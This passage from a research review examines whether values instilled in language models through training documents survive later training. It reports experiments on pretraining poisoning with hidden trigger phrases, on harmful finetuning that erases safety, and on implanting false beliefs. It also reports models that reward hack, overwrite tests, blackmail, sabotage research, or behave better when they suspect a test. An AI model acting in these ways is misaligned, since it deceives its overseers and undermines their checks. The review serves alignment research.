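Tice and colleagues are the only team compared here that added documents during the main pretraining run, but they added their stories only in midtraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained a Llama base model on synthetic text about compassion, notes that adding text late could make its effect look unusually strong because the model learned it last, or could make it less effective than if it had been mixed in from the start.

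In their agentic tests, Li and colleagues added the documents even later, to models that were already assistants, to test whether the method would help production models. In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one commenter argued that it matters whether the documents come before or after assistant training. A model without an established identity could treat the documents as a description of itself, while one that already identifies as an AI in training could treat them as a list of what its developers want to see, and pretend to match it. A member of the team replied that the method normally starts from a base model, and that more realistic and varied documents should reduce the risk. The team has not published a comparison of the two orders.

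Most of the positive results also come from developers testing their own methods. Li and colleagues worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, two of the company's researchers advised them, and three people worked on both Anthropic studies. Both studies use the same family of staged scenarios, which Anthropic had published earlier. This makes the independent replication by Baines and colleagues especially valuable. It confirmed the drop in agentic misalignment much more clearly than it confirmed the claim that documents determine which value a model learns.

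## What does later training erase, and what does it leave?

After a model learns to behave as its documents describe, developers usually train it further for coding, reasoning and long tasks, and customers may finetune it on their own data. According to a theory called elasticity, behaviour learned in pretraining should outlast this later training, because a model tends to slip back towards its pretraining when disturbed. Tice and colleagues initially thought they had seen this, but a larger repeat of their test did not show it.

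### Training as compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) base the theory in *Language Models Resist Alignment* on the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress a text file by giving short codes to probable tokens and long codes to improbable ones. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. The length of the compressed file is therefore the model's loss on the text, measured in bits, and lowering the loss shortens the file.

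A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible texts, and assume that a model can learn only the top layers of the tree. When a model learns from several datasets, they take its probability for each branch to be an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes $|D_i|$:

$$p(\text{branch}) = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i(\text{branch})}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

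The largest dataset dominates this average. Now let $D_1$ be the pretraining corpus, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set of later finetuning data. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for how well the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, adjusted so that the two are comparable. The theorem describes what happens as $D_3$ grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1$$

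The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the corpus is $k$ times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

For example, suppose the corpus has a trillion tokens and the alignment data has a billion, so $k$ is 1,000, and the constant factor is 1. If later finetuning raises the loss on pretraining text by 0.0005 per token, the loss on the alignment data rises by 0.5 per token. The average pretraining token becomes 0.05% less probable, which nobody would notice, while the average alignment token becomes 39% less probable.

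The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent and follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, and that the model compresses them all together in no particular order. In real training, the data comes in an order, and recent data has more influence. If each dataset's influence were proportional to its size, a billion tokens of conversations would hardly affect a model pretrained on a trillion, yet this much finetuning can turn a base model into an assistant.

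The direction of the change is also a problem, because Ji and colleagues interpret a rise in the adjusted rate as a loss of fit. They define that rate as the maximum code length minus the actual code length, so it rises when compression improves. The derivation supports the claim that the two rates of change differ by a factor of about $k$, but the claim that later finetuning worsens the fit has to rest on experiments.

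### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that moving a model back towards its pretrained state is easier than moving it further away. They finetuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, saved three snapshots during each run, and collected each snapshot's answers to new prompts. They then trained later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones. Training back towards the earlier snapshot gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to almost 0.1.

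This result has a simpler explanation than a pull from pretraining. A later snapshot has already trained on all the data that shaped the earlier one, while the earlier snapshot has not seen the later data. That difference alone could make going back easier.

The other prediction is rebound: the further a model is trained in one direction, the faster it returns when training reverses. The team finetuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better but fell faster, dropping below the others before levelling off. The team saw the same pattern with film reviews when they put the negative examples first, so the effect does not depend on whether the first behaviour is good or bad.

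Rebound grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining. That fits the theory, but larger models also learn faster from any finetuning data, including negative examples. A cleaner test would finetune the models on neutral text and check whether they drift towards the base model's behaviour. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity systematically across all of pretraining and alignment.

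### A slice of the corpus

Even if elasticity holds, it may not favour putting values into pretraining. The pretraining corpus is the dataset that dominates, but the theorem concerns the size of each dataset, and value-laden text is only a small part of that corpus. In the main runs of Tice and colleagues, it came to about 5 billion of the 500 billion tokens. If we treat that text as a separate dataset, $k$ is 99, so the model's fit to it should change about 100 times as fast as its fit to the rest.

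Tice and colleagues post-trained on 2.15 million conversations, or about 2 billion tokens if each conversation averaged a thousand. The theorem then implies that their documents should last about two and a half times as well as the post-training data, rather than hundreds of times. The documents they added late totaled only 500 million tokens, so those should last less well than the post-training data.

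Post-training removed more of the effect of documents added in midtraining than of those added at the very end. These two late additions were equally large, so size alone doesn't explain the results either.

A slice of the corpus could persist as well as the whole if the rest of the corpus taught the same thing. The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent, but stories about an honest AI overlap with a great deal of ordinary writing about honest people. Much less of the other text supports the idea that an *AI* is honest, and science fiction often contradicts it. A model that reverted to its pretraining might keep its general understanding of honesty but lose the expectation that an AI assistant is honest, in which case elasticity would bring back the conduct developers wanted to replace.

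### Safety training added last

One of the main reasons to try intervening earlier in training is that late safety training is fragile. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) finetuned two assistants on harmless datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5 before and after one pass over each dataset.

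| Finetuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% | not tested |

A very small number of deliberately harmful examples was enough to do far more damage. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after finetuning was 21.8% instead of 31.8%, and 1,000 did no better. Some kinds of request, such as those involving malware or fraud, were consistently more affected than others.

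Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. The second explanation seems particularly relevant to Alpaca, where the assistant almost always does what the user asks, so even harmless examples can teach a model to comply.

A year later, an overlapping team (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reason why so little training does so much damage. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained models and their base models on harmful answers. These differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

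The researchers then gave *base* models the opening of a refusal and let them continue. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. These models had no safety training, but their pretraining text included enough refusals for them to learn how to continue one. Safety training therefore only had to make the opening more likely. When a harmful reply had already begun, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

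Ordinary training methods do little to correct this. Example conversations written for training don't usually show an assistant starting a harmful answer and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the later tokens of a harmful answer, so training doesn't penalize what it would write there. When the team added examples in which the assistant breaks off a harmful answer and refuses, the models often became harder to attack.

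Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and later results are more encouraging. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn partway through harmful replies. It reports that the models' internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the reply had gone. So a model can represent a reply as harmful and still continue it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting the preference data in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe text, and the gain extended well past the opening of the reply. Shallow safety therefore results from particular training methods, and post-training can produce deeper safety.

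### When should safety text start?

Most research on safety in pretraining adds safety material from the beginning. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested other starting points using the rewritten text, refusals and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, adding this material from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never (labelled 100%). The models trained only on safe text until the material was added, so the 100% model trained only on safe text throughout.

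The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after further finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They generated replies with ordinary sampling, which draws each token at random from the model's ten most probable candidates, and with SafeBeam, the earlier study's search procedure based on the warning tags.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
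|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After finetuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, safety depends on what the model tends to write, but SafeBeam also relies on how well the model predicts the warning tag, which requires recognising harmful text. A model that sees tagged text throughout pretraining has more chances to learn which text gets the tag. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe text most easily using the internal states of models trained with the tags from the start.

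The model with the best recognition thus did not have the best default conduct. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first, and that very early safety text may teach it superficial rules. But after the mathematics finetuning, starting safety text at 0% of pretraining also did well under ordinary sampling, so the case for delaying it is weaker in the test that matters most for durability.

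Models that started on safety text earlier also saw more of it in total, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Quantity can't explain everything, because the models with the most safety text were not always the safest. The reported variation for ordinary sampling comes from generating replies five times, not from repeating the pretraining, so small differences between starting points could be chance. The clearest result is that the base model trained only on safe text was the *least* safe under ordinary sampling, as in the earlier work by Maini and colleagues.

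Introducing safety material early didn't noticeably harm general ability. The model given it from the start averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, while the others averaged between 35.6% and 36.7%. Under ordinary sampling, models given it earlier were also slightly more willing to help with harmless requests.

### What planted text leaves behind

Security researchers have studied whether an outsider could plant text on the web that still affects a model's behaviour after its developers have finished training it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. They then trained the models for helpfulness and safety, using supervised finetuning and preference optimisation.

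They planted four kinds of behaviour, each in a separate set of models. In three of them, a particular phrase in the prompt made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no special phrase and was a set of beliefs and preferences, such as favouring one brand of printer or giving a wrong answer about which of two states is larger. All of these outlasted post-training except compliance with harmful requests, which did not measurably persist.

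One reason may be that safety training directly opposed compliance, while the later data didn't correct the model's views on printers. But safety training didn't remove every trace, since the models often gave incoherent answers when the prompt contained the phrase. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful reply. Earlier research had found that safety training failed to remove hidden behaviours added by finetuning, so we can't assume that it always removes what it opposes.

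The planted beliefs are the closest of the four to values, because they affect ordinary conversations. They also show that very little text can be enough to create a lasting preference, since 0.1% is a tenth of the share that Tice and colleagues used. However, the test questions were rewordings of comparisons the models had seen in training. Preferring the same printer when somebody rephrases the question is a much smaller step than behaving honestly in an unfamiliar situation.

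In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents. A few hundred of these documents had a similar effect at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For this kind of behaviour, the effect depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus.

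This is hard to reconcile with the theory that relative size decides what a model retains. But it doesn't mean that a few hundred stories about honesty would make a model honest. A rare phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from other text. A story about an AI deciding whether to admit a mistake resembles thousands of other passages in the corpus, many of which end differently. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also notes that both studies tested only chatbots' written responses and not agents' actions.

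### Overlap and conflict

A simple approximation helps to explain why some later training erases so much and other training so little. Suppose a model in situation $x$ chooses between an honest and a dishonest reply, and let $z(x)$ be the log-odds of the honest one. The model then takes one small training step on a different situation, $x'$. The log-odds in the original situation change by roughly

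$$\Delta z(x) \approx \eta\,K(x,x')\,\bigl(y' - p(x')\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y'$ is 1 if the training example shows the honest reply and 0 if it shows the dishonest one, and $p(x')$ is the model's probability of honesty in $x'$ before the step. The overlap $K(x,x')$ is the product of the gradients of the two log-odds, and it is large when the model uses the same parameters in the same way for both situations.

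Later training erases a behaviour when the overlap is large and the examples conflict with what the model would have done. If a model is honest with probability 0.99, an honest example raises its log-odds of honesty by 0.01 times the learning rate times the overlap. A dishonest example lowers them by 0.99 times the same product, so it has as much effect as 99 honest ones. This approximation only holds for small steps, and the overlap between two moral situations is hard to calculate in advance.

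Mathematics problems have little in common with deciding whether to deceive someone, so surviving finetuning on them is weaker evidence of durability than it seems. Alpaca overlaps more with harmful requests, because both are instructions from a user, and its examples favour compliance. In the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment, finetuning on multiple-choice questions and Python left the models' misalignment rates almost unchanged, while finetuning on harmful advice made them all badly misaligned. A demanding test would use coding or office tasks that reward a model more for hiding a failure than for reporting it.

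*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an Anthropic study from January 2025, shows a similar split between what later training removes and what it leaves. The team trained models on one of two sets of synthetic documents, one describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations. Models trained on the first set became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests meant to check their code.

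The team then applied several kinds of post-training, including supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless conduct. All of them removed the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting tests, and most brought reward hacking back to its normal level. But some models still reasoned slightly more often about how to maximise their reward. Since ordinary post-training undid most of the change that descriptions alone had produced, a developer who uses documents to instil *good* conduct should expect later training to be just as able to remove it when the two conflict. The benefit lasted in Anthropic's later runs with constitutional documents, which involved no such conflict.

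### Knowledge a model never had

Removing text from pretraining can have a more lasting effect than adding it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, without harming the models' other abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by finetuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods.

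Safety training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches it to refuse, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. If that knowledge was filtered out of the pretraining data, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes much more data. But the filtered models could still use the information when somebody put it in the prompt.

Withholding knowledge can't produce good conduct in the same way, because deceiving someone takes no specialist knowledge, and a model that has read ordinary fiction and news knows what a lie is. This may be why removing text about AI made so little lasting difference in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The lasting effect of missing knowledge is a good reason to filter dangerous technical material, but it gives little reason to expect that the effects of adding text about values will last as well.

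### Does supervised finetuning decide conduct?

If later training can remove most of what documents teach, post-training may matter more than the documents do. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, which gives evidence that one part of post-training, supervised finetuning, matters a great deal. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the supervised finetuning that Gemini normally receives. They compared the results with the finished commercial models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other stages.

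The comparison covered moral dilemmas about AI, unsafe replies, unnecessary refusals, and a coding task that models could pass by cheating. The team also looked for behaviours in replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. On most of these measures, the finetuned models closely resembled the finished ones. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that supervised finetuning is a good place to intervene. They caution that the result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

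The title credits supervised finetuning with more than the experiment can show. Both models in each comparison had the same pretraining, so the test shows that pretraining and supervised finetuning together produce most of the relevant behaviour, and that reinforcement learning adds little. It can't show how much of that behaviour would change if the pretraining text were different. The finding favours upweighting in one respect, since it suggests that Gemini's reinforcement learning leaves earlier tendencies largely intact.

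Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that filtering transcripts with an unwanted trait out of the finetuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits included expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. This suggests that the visible examples of a trait are not its only source. The model may be picking up the trait from less obvious features of the remaining transcripts, or it may already have had the tendency from pretraining.

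### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

OpenAI's study of beneficial traits more strongly challenges the idea that good conduct has to start in pretraining. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded replies that showed the intended trait. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

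The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three evaluations. The gains included less deception, less reward hacking and better answers to medical questions. The team got these results without first training the model on synthetic documents about the desired behaviour.

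To test how broadly the effect generalizes, the team trained another model with trait conversations about health only. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Most of the experiments with documents used test scenarios closer to the training text, usually involving the same kinds of choice.

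Practising on morally difficult situations was not enough without rewards for the traits. When the team kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. With rewards for the traits, it improved on seven.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to make the models behave badly by instructing them, in a system prompt, to act as careless medical advisers. The comparison model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well when prompted to give careful advice, so the trait-trained model had not just become worse at following prompts.

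They also finetuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how much each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the trait-trained model. One would hope for this pattern from a disposition, and pretraining on aligned-AI documents did not produce it in Tice and colleagues' models. But the two experiments used very different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is the better method.

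The test also doesn't show that the traits were responsible, because its comparison model had no reinforcement learning of any kind, unlike the one in the earlier evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change regardless of what it rewards, and they call the evidence preliminary. Repeating the test with a model that had only the usual reinforcement learning would show how much the traits contributed. Adding models pretrained with and without value-laden text would show whether that pretraining and the later reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects, or whether the reinforcement learning makes the value-laden text unnecessary.

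## How can a disposition be told apart from imitation?

One objection is that a language model's good conduct can only be imitation. The model predicts text, and when it replies as an assistant, it writes what it predicts an assistant would write. Adding stories about honest AI systems to its training data doesn't change this. If everything a model does is imitation, there is no real distinction between imitation and disposition, and comparing models trained with and without value-laden text makes no sense.

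### A model that always plays a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this view in detail and credits the general idea to earlier writers. To predict what a person in a story or a forum thread will do next, a model has to represent that person's aims and habits. Pretraining therefore teaches it to portray a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

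Some evidence comes from behaviour that no developer would have trained on purpose. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, in which it privately thought about not revealing its secret goal, and stopped before naming the goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example of a rogue AI's goal. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' internal states that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

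Write $x$ for the situation in the prompt, $a$ for an action and $c$ for a character. On this view, the model's conduct is an average over the characters it might be playing:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid c, x)$$

Suppose a model can play only two AI characters, one that deceives people 1% of the time and one that does so 50% of the time. In an ordinary chat, the model gives the first character a weight of 95%, so it deceives in about 3% of cases. In a tense story about an AI facing replacement, that weight drops to 60% and the rate of deception rises to 21%, although neither character has changed. If added stories about honest AI systems raise the first character's weight in that story from 60% to 90%, the rate falls to 6%, so on this reading upweighting changes how likely each character is.

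Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They think this matters most for traits that fiction rarely shows, such as being comfortable with being switched off. They cite Tice and colleagues as evidence that accounts of good and bad AI systems each shift the finished assistant toward the behavior described. That is only partly right, because the model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout pretraining was *less* misaligned after post-training than the model trained on unfiltered data, which the simplest version of the persona view doesn't predict.

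The strictest version treats all finetuning as evidence about who the Assistant is and holds that the model still only predicts text. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong. In one of their tests, a user says a coin flip will decide whether they ask a harmless probability question or ask for help poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the side leading to the harmless question 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 texts like this, its base model typically gave the two sides about even odds. The coin result was part of the user's message, so finetuning had changed the model's predictions for more than the Assistant's replies.

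### The same model under another name

If a model's conduct depends on the character it plays, changing the character's name should change the conduct. This would explain a result from Kutasov and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where the AI can sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still committed sabotage fairly often as Claude.

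The safety training had apparently improved the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI. A model shows values tied to one character only when something cues that character. This matters because businesses often rename the assistant, and a long task can contain very little that identifies the AI as Claude.

Developers can fix this in two ways. They can strengthen the link, so that the model plays the trained character whatever the prompt calls it. Minder and colleagues' reflections work roughly like this, since they come after the marker that opens every assistant turn. Or developers can improve what the model expects of AI characters in general, as Kutasov and colleagues intended their stories to do. If the stories work that way, training on them should narrow the gap between the names, and repeating the name test on the trained models would be an easy way to check.

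The name result comes from one model and one scenario. Another possible explanation is that a model is quicker to suspect a test when the prompt calls it Claude, and behaves better for that reason.

### What is left of the contrast

Even if a model is always playing some character, it matters how widely and how firmly the good conduct holds. In the formula above, width is the range of situations in which the good character keeps a high weight, and firmness is how much argument, reward or further training it takes to lower that weight. A model shows shallow mimicry if the good character dominates only in prompts that resemble the training text. If the character dominates in almost all situations and its weight is hard to lower, the model has a disposition in every sense that matters to a user, even though it acquired that disposition by predicting text.

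Part of the objection remains, because something other than a character might decide which character appears. Marks and colleagues describe possibilities ranging from a model that has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask to a model that is a neutral simulator. In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged. They are unsure how completely their account explains what assistants do, but they note that finetuned models given text outside the chat format usually continue it much as base models would. This is evidence against strong hidden goals, but it doesn't rule out a simple switching mechanism. If that mechanism brought out the honest character whenever someone seemed to be checking, it would be very hard to tell from a disposition.

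### How deeply can a model hold a fact?

The best-developed tests of depth concern facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models to accept false claims and then checked whether the claims behaved like ordinary knowledge. For each of 24 claims of varying plausibility, they finetuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open assistant model, on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the claim in a system prompt, and they tried model editing, which directly alters the parameters that link a subject to a fact.

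They looked for three properties:

- *Generality.* A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also take it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where nobody mentions baking temperatures.
- *Robustness.* The belief should survive an instruction to ignore recent training and reason from first principles, a request to find the errors in a text that assumes the claim, and four turns of argument with another model.
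- *Internal representation.* A simple classifier, or probe, that has learned to separate true from false statements using the model's internal state should label the claim as true.

Model editing did badly throughout. Prompting did well on generality, but the model often gave up the belief under pressure. The documents did well on both generality and resistance to pressure, though the results depended on how plausible the claim was.

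| Kind of claim | Example | Used in tasks and estimates | Survives challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Yes | Yes |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour | Yes | Yes |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Yes | Mostly |
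| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Often not |

(The untrained model already leaned towards many of the false claims in the first row, so those results are less impressive than they look.)

The gravity model is a good example of shallow mimicry in a factual setting. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and its estimates of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars changed to match. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

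They also checked whether a trained model might be pretending. An ordinary model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on open questions, but its performance dropped once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The document-trained models mostly kept affirming the claim. In Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had a negligible effect on six implanted beliefs. A model that settled on an answer early in its reasoning rarely reversed it.

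The internal test was less decisive because the standard probe labelled most of the implanted claims as true whether they came from documents or only from a prompt. It therefore couldn't distinguish a belief that survives argument from one that doesn't.

Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched its internal state for any direction that separated true from false, including on subjects the probe had not trained on. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe some of the claims the probe caught, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probe may have detected those words instead of falsehood.

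Variety mattered here much as it did in the experiments with invented biographies. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and compared paraphrases of a single description with documents from a growing number of prompts. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on tests of indirect reasoning, so direct questions alone would have missed the difference.

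For the more plausible claims, training on 2,000 documents for about 20 passes worked as well as training on 40,000 documents once. For one blatantly false claim, the repetition lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method that combines prompting with training. The model trains on documents paired with a system prompt that states the relevant fact, which should teach it to treat any fact stated there as true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from a plain prompt but gave way more easily in long arguments than beliefs trained from documents alone. This fits the idea that behavior is less robust when it depends on a cue. But the prompt-based method used only 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for training on documents alone, so the amount of text may explain part of the gap.

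### From facts to values

Slocum and colleagues did not test values, which they list as a limitation. Their method should carry over best to values that can be stated as facts about a character. For example, documents can teach a model that "this assistant reports its own mistakes" just as they teach any other claim. On the persona view, a model that accepts this claim will tend to act accordingly when it plays the assistant.

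Their results on plausibility may carry over too. On most measures, the probability that the untrained model gave to a false claim explained about 60% of the variation in how deeply the documents implanted it. By analogy, documents should easily strengthen conduct that the base model already rates as likely for an AI. Conduct it rates as unlikely, such as accepting permanent shutdown calmly, should be harder to strengthen and require more text and more variety.

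The analogy fails when acting on a value requires the model to give something up. A model that writes 450°F into the oven's code has no reason to prefer the true figure. But a model that has hidden an error gains by keeping quiet, and it can do so while knowing that honest assistants speak up. Baines and colleagues' shipping model kept endorsing its charter while choosing the cheapest crew, and early versions of Gemini could recite traits that they didn't reliably show. A model like these could pass every test of its beliefs about what a good assistant does.

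The robustness tests therefore need a second version for values. In this version, the four-turn argument should be that deception is justified, rather than that the claim is false, and the test should include a real incentive, such as a bonus for a clean record. Probes can help, but as before, a reading taken at one moment can't show whether a trait is lasting or part of a temporary role. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in a model's internal state for traits such as flattery and malice. Both training and prompts can move a model along these directions.

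How often a model mentions a value is also a poor measure of whether it has the disposition. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on the synthetic documents mentioned the implanted claim even when answering distantly related questions. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix greatly reduced this without much effect on the depth of the belief. Frequent talk about honesty may therefore reflect how the training data was mixed and formatted rather than a disposition to be honest.

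### Tracing conduct back to the text

Another approach is to find the training passages that most influenced a particular reply. Suppose a model admits an error. If those passages share the reply's wording, that suggests mimicry. If they share only the idea, the model has learned something more general.

Influence functions estimate this without retraining. They ask how the probability of an output $o$ would change if a document $d$ had slightly more weight in training, which is upweighting on the smallest possible scale. For a fully trained model, the answer is approximately

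$$\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(o)}{\partial w(d)} \approx \nabla \log p_\theta(o)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(d).$$

Here $w(d)$ is the document's weight in the training loss, and each gradient $\nabla$ shows how a small change in the parameters alters a log-probability. The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the total loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. The influence is large when the parameter changes that make $d$ more probable also make $o$ more probable without sharply raising the loss on the rest of the corpus.

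For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have a billion billion entries, so nobody can compute its inverse directly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the influential passages were related to the output in more abstract ways. This is encouraging for upweighting because it suggests that a larger model can draw on a story's idea and not only its wording.

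Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage's influence dropped to nearly zero when they reversed the order of its key phrases. Berglund and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model's answers. A model that learned "A was the mayor of B" could not name the mayor of B. So a passage's influence can be abstract in some respects and still depend on word order.

These estimates are weak evidence on their own. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. One cause is the approximation of $H^{-1}$. Another is that the formula assumes the model has converged, and finetuning may stop before it has. The most basic problem is that what matters here is behaviour, and a change in the parameters doesn't always correspond to a change in behaviour.

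Later work on Gemini by Google DeepMind traced safety-related behavior to pretraining and supervised finetuning together, but not to particular texts. The surest way to learn how a set of documents affects a model is still to train one model with them and another without them. Influence functions could then suggest which documents to leave out next.

### Conduct during a test

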